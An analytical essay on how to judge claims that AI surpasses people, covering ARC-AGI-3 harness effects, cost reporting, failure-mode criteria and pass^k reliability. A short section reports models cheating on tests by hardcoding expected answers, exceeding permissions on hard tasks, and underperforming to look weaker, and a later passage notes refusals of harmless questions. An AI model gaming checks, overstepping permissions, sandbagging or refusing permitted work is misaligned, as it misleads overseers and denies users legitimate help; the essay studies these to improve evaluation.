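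An AI can also score well below 100% and still do better than the average human tester. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. People who get stuck on a level have no effect on its baseline. Suppose four out of ten people finish a level, in 30, 40, 50 and 90 actions. The foundation takes the third-best result, 50, as the baseline. If scores above 100% count as 100%, the ten people average 33% on that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

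### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for the 55 private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

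| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

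The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness, but they come from different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points at max effort to about 80 at low effort.

Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the model also contributed, contrary to the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In July, OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two memory features switched on. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's score on the harder private games.

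With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is good evidence that it is superhuman at learning these games, as measured by the number of actions. The benchmark score alone could not have shown the size of the lead, because it is capped at 100%.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not prove that a system was AGI. Its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can create new ideas, and plans to launch it in early 2027.

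Newer models show the same gap between harnesses. The table combines the scores that ARC Prize and Faisal report with Astra's.

| Model | Released | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | 70.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 by about two points with the adapter but behind by about 11 with the Standard harness. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the leading models, but the Standard scores still differ widely.

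### Testing the model or the whole system

ARC Prize had good evidence for its original plan to report official scores only from a minimal harness. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without one of these harnesses and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the same harness. A harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to solve certain games, and those ideas may be useless in others.

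Human ingenuity can also make up for a weaker model. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness into which ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could. The harness scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best models were scoring below 1% on the private ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built for the competition from a compressed open model. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves and records the results in files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the games may not have been the same, and the higher score does not show that the smaller model is more capable in general.

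OpenAI objects that a minimal harness is not neutral either. The version it criticised in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, and human testers could remember their earlier thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair.

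A shared, minimal harness is useful for comparing models with each other, but to compare a system with people, it makes more sense to test what customers will use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges the awkward consequence that the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. This is less of a problem for a claim about performance, since an accountant with a calculator does produce better accounts.

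The choice of harness should still have limits. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. They are more like a person's memory than coaching for a particular exam. But a company that builds one harness for puzzle games and another for office work has tested two systems, and it can't combine their best results into a claim about one. The fairest procedure would be to fix a single harness before anyone sees the tasks and use it for everything the claim covers.

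Tools also make it harder to compare a model's score with a human's. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built its own map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. The human testers did not have a code interpreter or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the human baseline.

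### Reporting cost and time

Astra's results show why a score should be reported with its cost. With the Standard harness, Astra cost almost twice as much to run with no reasoning as at max effort, and it scored much lower. It probably cost more because a model that thinks less makes more moves, and each move costs money. A setting that looks cheaper can therefore be worse value, and buyers can't tell without seeing the full table of scores and costs.

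At high effort with the adapter, Astra cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 19 to 27 times as much. An employer would care about these hiring prices. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity would cost 0.067 cents per game, but that figure can't fairly be compared with Astra's price, which has to cover chips and buildings as well as power.

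The ARC-AGI-3 score does not include time, which needs to be reported separately. The human testers tried about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes per game. An AI that took a day per game could still score 100%. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast as the Standard runs and used about half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

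Limits on a run can also affect the score. To save money, the foundation stops an AI that has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. It calls the effect on the score negligible because an AI that needs that many actions would earn at most 4% for the level. But if stopping the AI ends the game, the AI also loses the chance to score on later levels, which carry more weight.

A good report would give the score, cost and time at every effort level, and identify the harness and any limits. It would also say which setting the testers had chosen in advance, because picking the best of six results overestimates performance when scores vary by chance. Testers don't always have time to run every effort level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports only a high-effort score, 30.2%, because the testing window was short. The report should also be dated, because published figures can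 change. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch, according to The Next Web.

### Cheating and underperformance

A model can also get a high score by cheating. For example, if testers check the model's program on only a few inputs, the model may write one that just returns the expected answers for those inputs.

Suppose a model passes 80 out of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 30 of those it passed. It passed 50 of the 70 tasks it attempted without cheating, or 71%. Had it not cheated at all, it would have scored 50% if it could do none of the other 30 tasks properly, and 80% if it could do all of them. To find out where in that range its score would fall, the testers would have to close the loophole and run the 30 tasks again.

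Behaviour can change a lot from one model to the next, so testing an earlier version is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

A benchmark score can also be too low because the model did less than it can. Suppose a model completes 60% of coding tasks when testers present them as ordinary work, but only 40% of equally hard tasks when they describe the work differently. If 60% is what the model can do, the lower score understates its ability by a third.

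Most benchmarks present each task in only one way, so they would not reveal whether a model performs better when the task is presented differently. Underperformance can hide a superhuman ability but cannot make a model appear to have one it lacks. Underperformance is therefore a greater danger when a company uses a low score to argue that a model is too weak to need stricter safeguards than when it uses a high score to claim superhuman ability.

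## Freedom from characteristic failure modes as a criterion

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a system can score 98% and still get one kind of question wrong every time. Some researchers therefore judge generality by looking for consistent weaknesses. On this view, a system is generally superhuman only if nobody can find a kind of task on which it predictably does worse than people do.

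### Months to find a hole

Demis Hassabis described one version of this criterion in a May 2025 interview (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). He said that anyone could find an obvious flaw in the chatbots of the time within a few minutes, such as failing at a school mathematics problem or a simple game. He said that finding such a flaw in an AGI should take a team of experts a couple of months. In January, he had said that AGI should show "consistent, robust behavior" across all cognitive tasks (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*).

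He gave a fuller version in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Testers would first try the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do, then give it to a few hundred of the world's best experts for a month or two. If the experts found no obvious flaw, Hassabis would be "pretty confident" that the system was fully general. Three hundred experts working for six weeks would together put in about 35 years of work, compared with the few minutes that one person needed to find a flaw in 2025.

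The two versions differ slightly. The first allows the system to have an obvious flaw as long as the experts need months to find it, while the second requires that they find no such flaw in the whole search.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, offers a similar test in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. The foundation's main definition of AGI follows Chollet's idea of learning efficiency, but Kamradt also gives an "observational" one, under which AGI will not have arrived until people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI can't. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks on a related principle, "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

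A task can be possible for humans without being easy for them. Very few people, for example, could develop a new theory in physics. The difference between possible and easy may soon matter, because ARC Prize wants to test invention next. If most people also fail the new test, a low score will show that AI is behind the most inventive people, which is a much weaker finding than being behind almost everyone.

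The phrase "humans can do" is ambiguous because it can refer to the average person or to a group. Kamradt says that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, while the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct answer to every question. A system that scored 80% would therefore beat the average person but still fail a fifth of the questions, all of which the group could answer.

Fridman mentioned another difficulty to Hassabis. Experts might soon take a system's strengths for granted and focus on its remaining limits, although people have obvious limits too. One remedy would be to have the experts also question human volunteers through the same interface, without telling them which answers came from people. A flaw would count against the system only if the system showed it more than the volunteers did.

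### Efficiency

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter standard called efficiency. As Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it, an agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. There are two kinds:

- Epistemic efficiency is about beliefs. You can't predict whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low.
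- Instrumental efficiency is about plans. By the agent's own goals, its plan is always at least as good as the best one you can think of.

An efficient agent can still be badly wrong. Arbital's example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know the exact number, but people should not be able to predict that it will overestimate by 10%. The superintelligence could also use any reasoning that led them to expect this, and lower its estimate accordingly.

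The invented figures below show how much efficiency and accuracy can differ. Two agents estimate the number of atoms in four stars, and each figure is the error as a percentage of the true number.

| Star | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | +10 |
| 2 | −40 | +10 |
| 3 | +30 | +10 |
| 4 | −40 | +10 |
| Average error | 0 | +10 |
| Average size of error, ignoring direction | 40 | 10 |

B's errors are much smaller, but B is the inefficient one. If the pattern continues, anyone who notices it can get the exact answer by dividing B's next estimate by 1.1. A's errors follow no pattern, so someone who knows nothing else about stars can't improve on A's estimates.

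An astronomer whose own estimates are always within 5% of the truth could tell that A's estimate is too high if it were 40% above theirs. A is therefore efficient relative to most people but not relative to the astronomer. To be efficient relative to everyone, an agent needs a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses.

Arbital compares this to the stock market. Share prices sometimes turn out to be very wrong, but hardly anyone believes someone who says they can reliably predict which large companies will rise by 10% next month.

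Arbital illustrates instrumental efficiency with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you think of plan Y, which seems to produce more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, it won't choose X unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. Chess programs are already efficient relative to ordinary players. If a program's move looks foolish to you, you should conclude that you have misunderstood the position. Arbital makes a weaker claim about grandmasters with hours to think, who may occasionally find a better move than the program did.

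### Defining a characteristic failure mode

Hassabis doesn't define an "obvious hole", and efficiency rules out every predictable error, however small. A more testable definition uses error rates:

> A class of inputs *C* is a characteristic failure mode of system *S*, relative to reference group *H*, if someone can describe *C* without using *S*'s answers to the inputs in it, and *S* has a higher error rate than *H* on new inputs from *C*.

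Without the first condition, a critic could define the class as "all the questions the system gets wrong", and every imperfect system would have a failure mode. Testers can still use a system's past mistakes to guess where it is weak, but they then have to write new questions to test the guess.

A suspected failure mode needs to be tested on new questions because random errors can look like a pattern. Suppose a system answers 2,000 questions, ten on each of 200 topics, and has a 2% chance of getting each question wrong, whatever the topic. On average, it will get two or more questions wrong on about three of the topics. A critic could report an error rate of at least 20% on each of these topics, but the rate would fall to about 2% with enough new questions.

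Now suppose the system makes 40 errors on the 2,000 questions, 30 of them on the 60 questions that ask for the time on a photographed clock. Its overall error rate is still 2%, but its error rate on clocks is 50%. If people get 5% of the clock questions wrong and the result holds for new photographs, clock reading is a characteristic failure mode.

A system's ignorance counts as a failure mode only when people have the knowledge it lacks. For example, a system without internet access will do badly on questions about yesterday's news that many people can answer, though giving it a search engine may be enough to fix this. A high error rate in predicting next week's lottery numbers does not count, because people cannot predict them either.

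An AI's answer can look wrong and still be correct. Fridman describes reading code written by an AI, deciding that it is wrong, and then having to ask whether he has missed something. Hassabis points out that in games you can settle such questions by seeing whether the move led to a win. Testers can often check code by running it. When there is no such check, they shouldn't count an answer as an error merely because it surprised them.

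A failure can also come from the test software, or harness. One ARC-AGI-3 game had six levels, and no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any beyond the first. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning. The failure came from the combination of model and harness, so reports of a failure mode should specify both.

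Lists of failure modes can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize found three recurring kinds of error in 160 ARC-AGI-3 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By September, Astra had nearly saturated the benchmark with the Provider Adapter. A list of errors made by last spring's models is a good guide to what to test next, but not evidence that a new model makes the same errors.

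### Is the criterion necessary?

A system that is claimed to beat people at every task must be free of characteristic failure modes, because a failure mode is by definition a kind of task that people do better. It can still have them if the claim is only that it beats people on average or at most tasks. The improved five-task system, for example, outperformed people on average but still read clocks much worse than they do.

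The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that odd errors are weak evidence against general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they see intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but they think any reduction of it to a single scale is arbitrary. In their view, a mistake that no person would make shows only that the system has a blind spot, whereas on a single scale it could place the system far below people.

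Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI works so differently that its strengths and weaknesses form patterns people aren't used to. They therefore expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem easy. For the same reason, an AI's high IQ score or pass on the bar exam is weak evidence about its other abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Critics took this as proof that such programs had never learned the concepts behind the labels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that the programs instead respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see.

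That is a good reply to the accusation that the programs understand nothing, but it doesn't remove the failure mode. In one respect it makes the failure mode clearer, because people can predict an error that follows consistently from certain features and produce it at will.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that people have blind spots, such as optical illusions. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. A machine that measured the lines would never make this mistake. It could use the arrowheads to trick people into choosing the wrong line, and could exploit biases in human judgement in the same way. Nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence, yet a test that disqualified AI for having any blind spot would disqualify people too.

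This is a strong objection to using the criterion to define general intelligence. It is a weaker objection to using the criterion to judge claims that AI has surpassed people, because human blind spots are part of the reason an AI can get ahead, while its own blind spots show where it is still behind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds are built differently. If they are right, the claim that AI beats people at every task will remain false, however impressive AI becomes.

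Large companies also combine great ability with predictable errors. A company can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. Yet Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Arbital concludes that companies are not superintelligences, but one could also conclude that an entity can far exceed any individual at many tasks and still make mistakes that individuals can foresee.

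One commenter on the Arbital page similarly argues that an AI's efficiency is enough for many interesting things to follow, but that almost none of them require it. An AI could be dangerous or economically valuable long before it was better than people in every way. The only fundamental change at that threshold, in the commenter's view, is in how hard it becomes for people to do anything useful.

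Another commenter tries to prove that any superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and that it would be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. The argument is valid, but it depends mainly on the second assumption. A system may misread clocks without detecting the error, even when anyone who glances at the photograph can see it. The proof therefore applies only to systems without such gaps in self-knowledge, and testers would still have to find out whether a given system has them.

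### Is it sufficient?

A system that performed exactly like the median adult on every task would have no striking gaps in its abilities and, compared with that adult, no characteristic failure modes, but it would not be superhuman at anything.

Comparing a mediocre system with specialists would reveal its weaknesses, since it would do worse than translators at translation and doctors at medicine. Similarly, the astronomer could predict agent A's errors when most people couldn't. A stronger reference group therefore rules out mediocre systems, but a system that exactly matched the best specialist in every field would still have no failure modes, even though it wouldn't outperform those specialists in their own fields.

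The criterion also needs evidence that the system does better than people on some tasks. The two requirements together resemble dominance in decision theory, where one option is at least as good as another in every case and better in some. A claim of general superhuman capability needs more than that, because a system could meet this standard by beating people only at chess and matching them on everything else. The system has to do better than people on virtually all tasks, except those where it can only tie because people already make no mistakes.

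Besides consistency, Hassabis would look for feats of invention, which he calls "lighthouse moments". One test would be to give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it came up with special and general relativity, as Einstein did. Another would be to see whether it could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. He would want several such feats, from more than one field, because his standard is everything that the best people in history have done with a human brain, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie.

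Fridman wondered whether one or two extraordinary feats might be more convincing than 10,000 ordinary tasks, but such feats measure something different from ordinary tasks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presented a set of easy questions that some AI models still get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Several models from different companies answered incorrectly.

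Experts searching for holes may also miss flaws in answers that are too difficult for them to check. Passing Hassabis's test would therefore be strong evidence about a system's performance on tasks that experts can judge, but much weaker evidence about its performance on other tasks.

### Failures that matter and curiosities

Testers who look hard enough will probably find something that any given system does worse than people. Whether such a weakness matters depends on how often it comes up and how much damage it does. If a system always fails on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 of those it receives, its overall error rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. That could be unimportant for a translation service, but for a system that prescribes drugs it could mean 100 wrong prescriptions in every million.

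These calculations change if an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can send only the kinds that make the system fail, however rare they are in ordinary use. People sorting holiday pictures will rarely come across a maliciously altered photograph, but someone trying to get a banned image past an automatic filter can send nothing else. Go programs far stronger than any professional have lost games to opponents who found a weakness that rarely matters in ordinary play.

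A seemingly trivial failure can also indicate a broader weakness. Another question from Kelly and colleagues asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Few people ever need to know this, and the researchers chose questions partly for "Shock Value", or how surprising it is when a leading model fails. But 73% of the wrong answers on their exam involved visual perception, and a model that confuses the letters on a sign may also misread a pressure gauge or a wiring diagram.

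Testers can find out how much a failure matters by defining a wider class of tasks and testing that too. If the model fails on neon signs but reads gauges and diagrams as well as people do, the failure matters little. If it fails on all of them, the real failure mode is something like "finding a particular detail in a picture", which affects a great deal of paid work. A developer who trains the model on thousands of neon signs may therefore improve its performance on neon signs without fixing the wider weakness.

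### The criterion that survives

The strongest defensible version keeps the idea of searching for predictable errors, but adds a lead over people and a limit on what the search has to find. For a system *S*, a reference group *H* and a range of tasks *T*:

To meet this criterion, *S* must outperform *H* by margin *m* on most of the tasks in *T*. After a search of stated effort *E*, the characteristic failure modes that testers have found must together affect no more than a share *w* of the tasks in *T*. None of these failure modes may cause serious harm in the intended use, including when an opponent chooses the inputs.

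The same harness has to be used throughout, and people have to attempt the same new questions as the system.

The share *w* quantifies "virtually all". If *w* is 1%, the system can be worse than people on up to one task in a hundred. Adding the failure modes together prevents a company from dismissing them one at a time. Fifty failure modes that each affect a different 0.1% of the work would each look negligible, but together they would affect 5% of it. Splitting "clocks and gauges" into two classes also doesn't change the total, whereas it could change the result when counting tasks by majority.

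In the earlier example, 60 of the 2,000 questions, or 3% of the range, were about clocks. The system would therefore fail if *w* were 1%, but pass if *w* were 5% and testers found no other failure modes. Whoever makes the claim should choose *w* before the search begins. They should also report how much effort went into the search, because finding no holes after 35 years of expert work is much stronger evidence than finding none after ten minutes.

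Testers can look for predictable errors even when nobody has described them as a class. They can show people the system's answers and let them change any they think are wrong. Suppose the system gets 950 out of 1,000 questions right, and people change 40 of its answers, correcting 30 and spoiling 10. The score rises to 970, so these people can recognise some of the system's errors, and the system is not efficient relative to them. The 30 corrected answers are a good place to start looking for a failure mode.

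If the changes don't improve the score, either the system is efficient relative to these people on these questions or they are poor at spotting its errors. Training them on examples of its past mistakes would help to tell these explanations apart. This test is close to the "human obsolescence" standard that Genewein and colleagues considered for ASI, in which a system does virtually as well alone as with people's help. It also measures whether people still have anything useful to add, which the first Arbital commenter thought was what efficiency was really about.

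## Measuring how reliably a system does easy tasks

Someone who gives a system the same easy job every day needs it to succeed every day, but a benchmark score is an average, so it can't show whether the system will. A system's reliability floor is the share of tasks within its ability that it gets right every time, across repeats and small variations. To measure it, researchers ask each question several times, both unchanged and with some details altered, and give credit only when every answer is right.

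### At least one success, or all of them

If a system has the same chance *p* of success on every try at a task, and the tries are independent, two measures describe what happens over *k* tries:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance that at least one try succeeds
>
> pass^k = *p*^*k*, the chance that all *k* tries succeed

With *p* = 90%, pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@8 suits work in which something can pick out the right answer, such as writing proofs that a computer checks, while pass^8 suits work in which every result goes straight to a customer.

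*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools and must follow a company policy. When the conversation ends, software checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

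Nobody knows *p* in advance, so testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what would happen if they drew *k* of those runs at random:

> pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
>
> pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If a system succeeds on five runs out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four of the runs, and 5 of those choices leave out the failed run. Its pass^4 on that task is therefore 33%, while its pass@4 is 100%. The testers then average each score over all the tasks.

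That average depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while system B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both score 90% on a single try, but A's pass^8 is 43% and B's is still 90%. Users can learn which tasks not to give B, but they can't avoid A's failures this way because A is equally likely to fail on any task.

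*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to measure consistency. With *k* = 8, the ratio is 0.48 for A and 1 for B. The ratio means little without the pass@1 score, since a system that could do only one task in a hundred but did it every time would also get 1.

### Building Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, combines repeated tries with small variations. The researchers started from social media posts of elementary mistakes by new models. They sorted the mistakes into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reversing a string of letters and seeing which way an arrow points, and wrote new "seed" questions for each skill.

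A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure on it had to look absurd. The researchers gave each candidate four times to each of five models, most of them leading models that spring, and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. This produced 321 seeds.

Next they wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture while keeping the skill and the difficulty the same. In one family, the seed task is to name the colour of the second letter in every word of a sentence. Its variants use other pictures and replace the second letters with the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. They also kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Six seeds did not yield four such variants, which left 315 families.

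The researchers then removed 64 families because fewer than three out of four people had solved the seed, and another 115 after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key or similar faults. They dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four questions per family and 544 in all. Pictures appear in 79 of the families.

Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools, giving 58,752 answers in total. A Gemini model graded them against the answer key. A Claude model then checked the answers marked wrong and judged only about 3% of them to be possibly right.

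### Sixteen right answers

The main measure, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family. It estimates the chance that a system would be right on all 16 tries, four at each question. One wrong answer among the 24 collected for a family cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

The five models with the highest family pass^4 score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 85.8% on family pass^4. The first calculated column in the table shows the family pass^4 each model would have if all 16 tries were independent and had the model's average chance of success. The second uses the model's measured pass^4 on single questions and assumes only that the four questions in a family are independent.

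| Model | One try | If all 16 tries were independent | If the four questions were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
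| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than 70% because its errors cluster on particular questions. It gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries. Its published averages are consistent with it getting about 11 questions wrong on all six tries, which would account for about 66 of the 73 errors. This clustering within single questions explains nearly all the difference between 70% and 92.4%, and clustering within families adds only about two points.

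Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. They cite another measure, family pass@4, on which the top models score between 99.3% and 100%. But this measure requires only one right answer per family, in 16 tries at four questions. A model that always solved one question in each family and never solved the other three would score 100%.

A fairer ceiling would require at least one right answer to each of the four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 of 97.9% on single questions suggests that it would score about 92% on that measure, practically the same as its family pass^4. Most of its shortfall therefore comes from questions that it can't do, at least in a handful of tries. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would score about 49% on the fairer ceiling but scores 18.6% on family pass^4, so it is inconsistent. On average across the 18 models, about half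 of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

Refusals count as failures too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless questions, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Are the failures characteristic?

Models from different companies tend to fail the same question in a family. In 122 families, at least two of the 18 models made mistakes, and in 83 of these a single question accounted for at least half of the failed tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while there were 11 wrong answers in total on the other three questions.

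However, a model that fails one question will usually get its variants right. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model ever failed, and it solved the other three on all six tries. The seed was the most-failed question in about a quarter of the families with any failure, as expected by chance.

These two findings support different conclusions about whether the model has characteristic failure modes. A characteristic failure mode has to be a class of inputs that someone can describe in advance. When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong six times out of six, anyone can predict that its seventh answer will be wrong too, but that question is a class with only one member. "Questions about the colours of letters in a picture" would be a proper class, but the evidence does not support most such classes, because the model usually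 solves similar questions.

Rival models' failures on the same picture still suggest that something about it is hard for all of them. The researchers' analysis of wrong answers suggests two possible causes. In 16% of wrong answers, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping another or drawn over, such as one of several keys bunched on a ring. In 8%, the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise without noticing the changed detail. Either could be a characteristic failure mode if it also caused models to make errors on new examples more often than people do.

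The link between variants may also be stronger in ordinary use than in this exam. The exam kept only variants that at least one model had already failed, so it contains few of the easy questions that would make some families look much easier than others.

### Pictures and extra reasoning

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. Questions with a picture were therefore at least about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as those without. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the miscounts were close to the correct number. AI models assigned these causes, so the percentages are approximate, but a second AI judge agreed with the first on 84% of cases.

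Longer reasoning improves a model's reliability much more on text tasks than on picture tasks. The table shows family pass^4 at low reasoning effort and at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols, low | Mathematics and symbols, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
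| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

Extra reasoning raised the average score of all 18 models by 28.5 points on awkward instructions, such as a ban on certain words or a required format, and by 1.9 points on counting objects. A likely explanation is that a model can recheck each step of a calculation, but if it misreads a picture, it keeps reasoning from the same misreading.

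The effort setting affects measured reliability much more than measured ability. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score falls by only 2.9 points, but its family pass^4 falls from 92.4% to 74.3%.

### Are people more reliable?

Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as easy for people to solve. Four people tried each seed on their own, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine, and typically took about a minute. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, their individual answers were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher than these people on a single try, although the models' scores also include the variants.

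Those 12 models did better even though the selection of questions favoured people. At least one model had failed each seed, and the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of the four people had solved. They then used the same people's answers as the baseline, which inflates it. If each person had an 80% chance of solving every question, at least three of the four would solve about 82% of the questions, and the four people's average score on those questions would be 87.5%. The filter would have raised their score by 7.5 points without any change in their ability. The real group scored 80.3% before the researchers removed any families and 90.8% afterwards. Some of that rise is genuine, because the removed questions included harder ones.

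Nobody measured people on all 16 tries, but the single-try figure sets some limits, provided that people find the variants as hard as the seeds:

- If a person's errors were independent on every try, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time.
- If they always repeated their first answer to a question, but their errors on the four questions were independent, they would do so about 68% of the time.
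- If they got each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, the figure would be 90.8%. It can't be higher, because anyone who gets all 16 right also gets the first one right.

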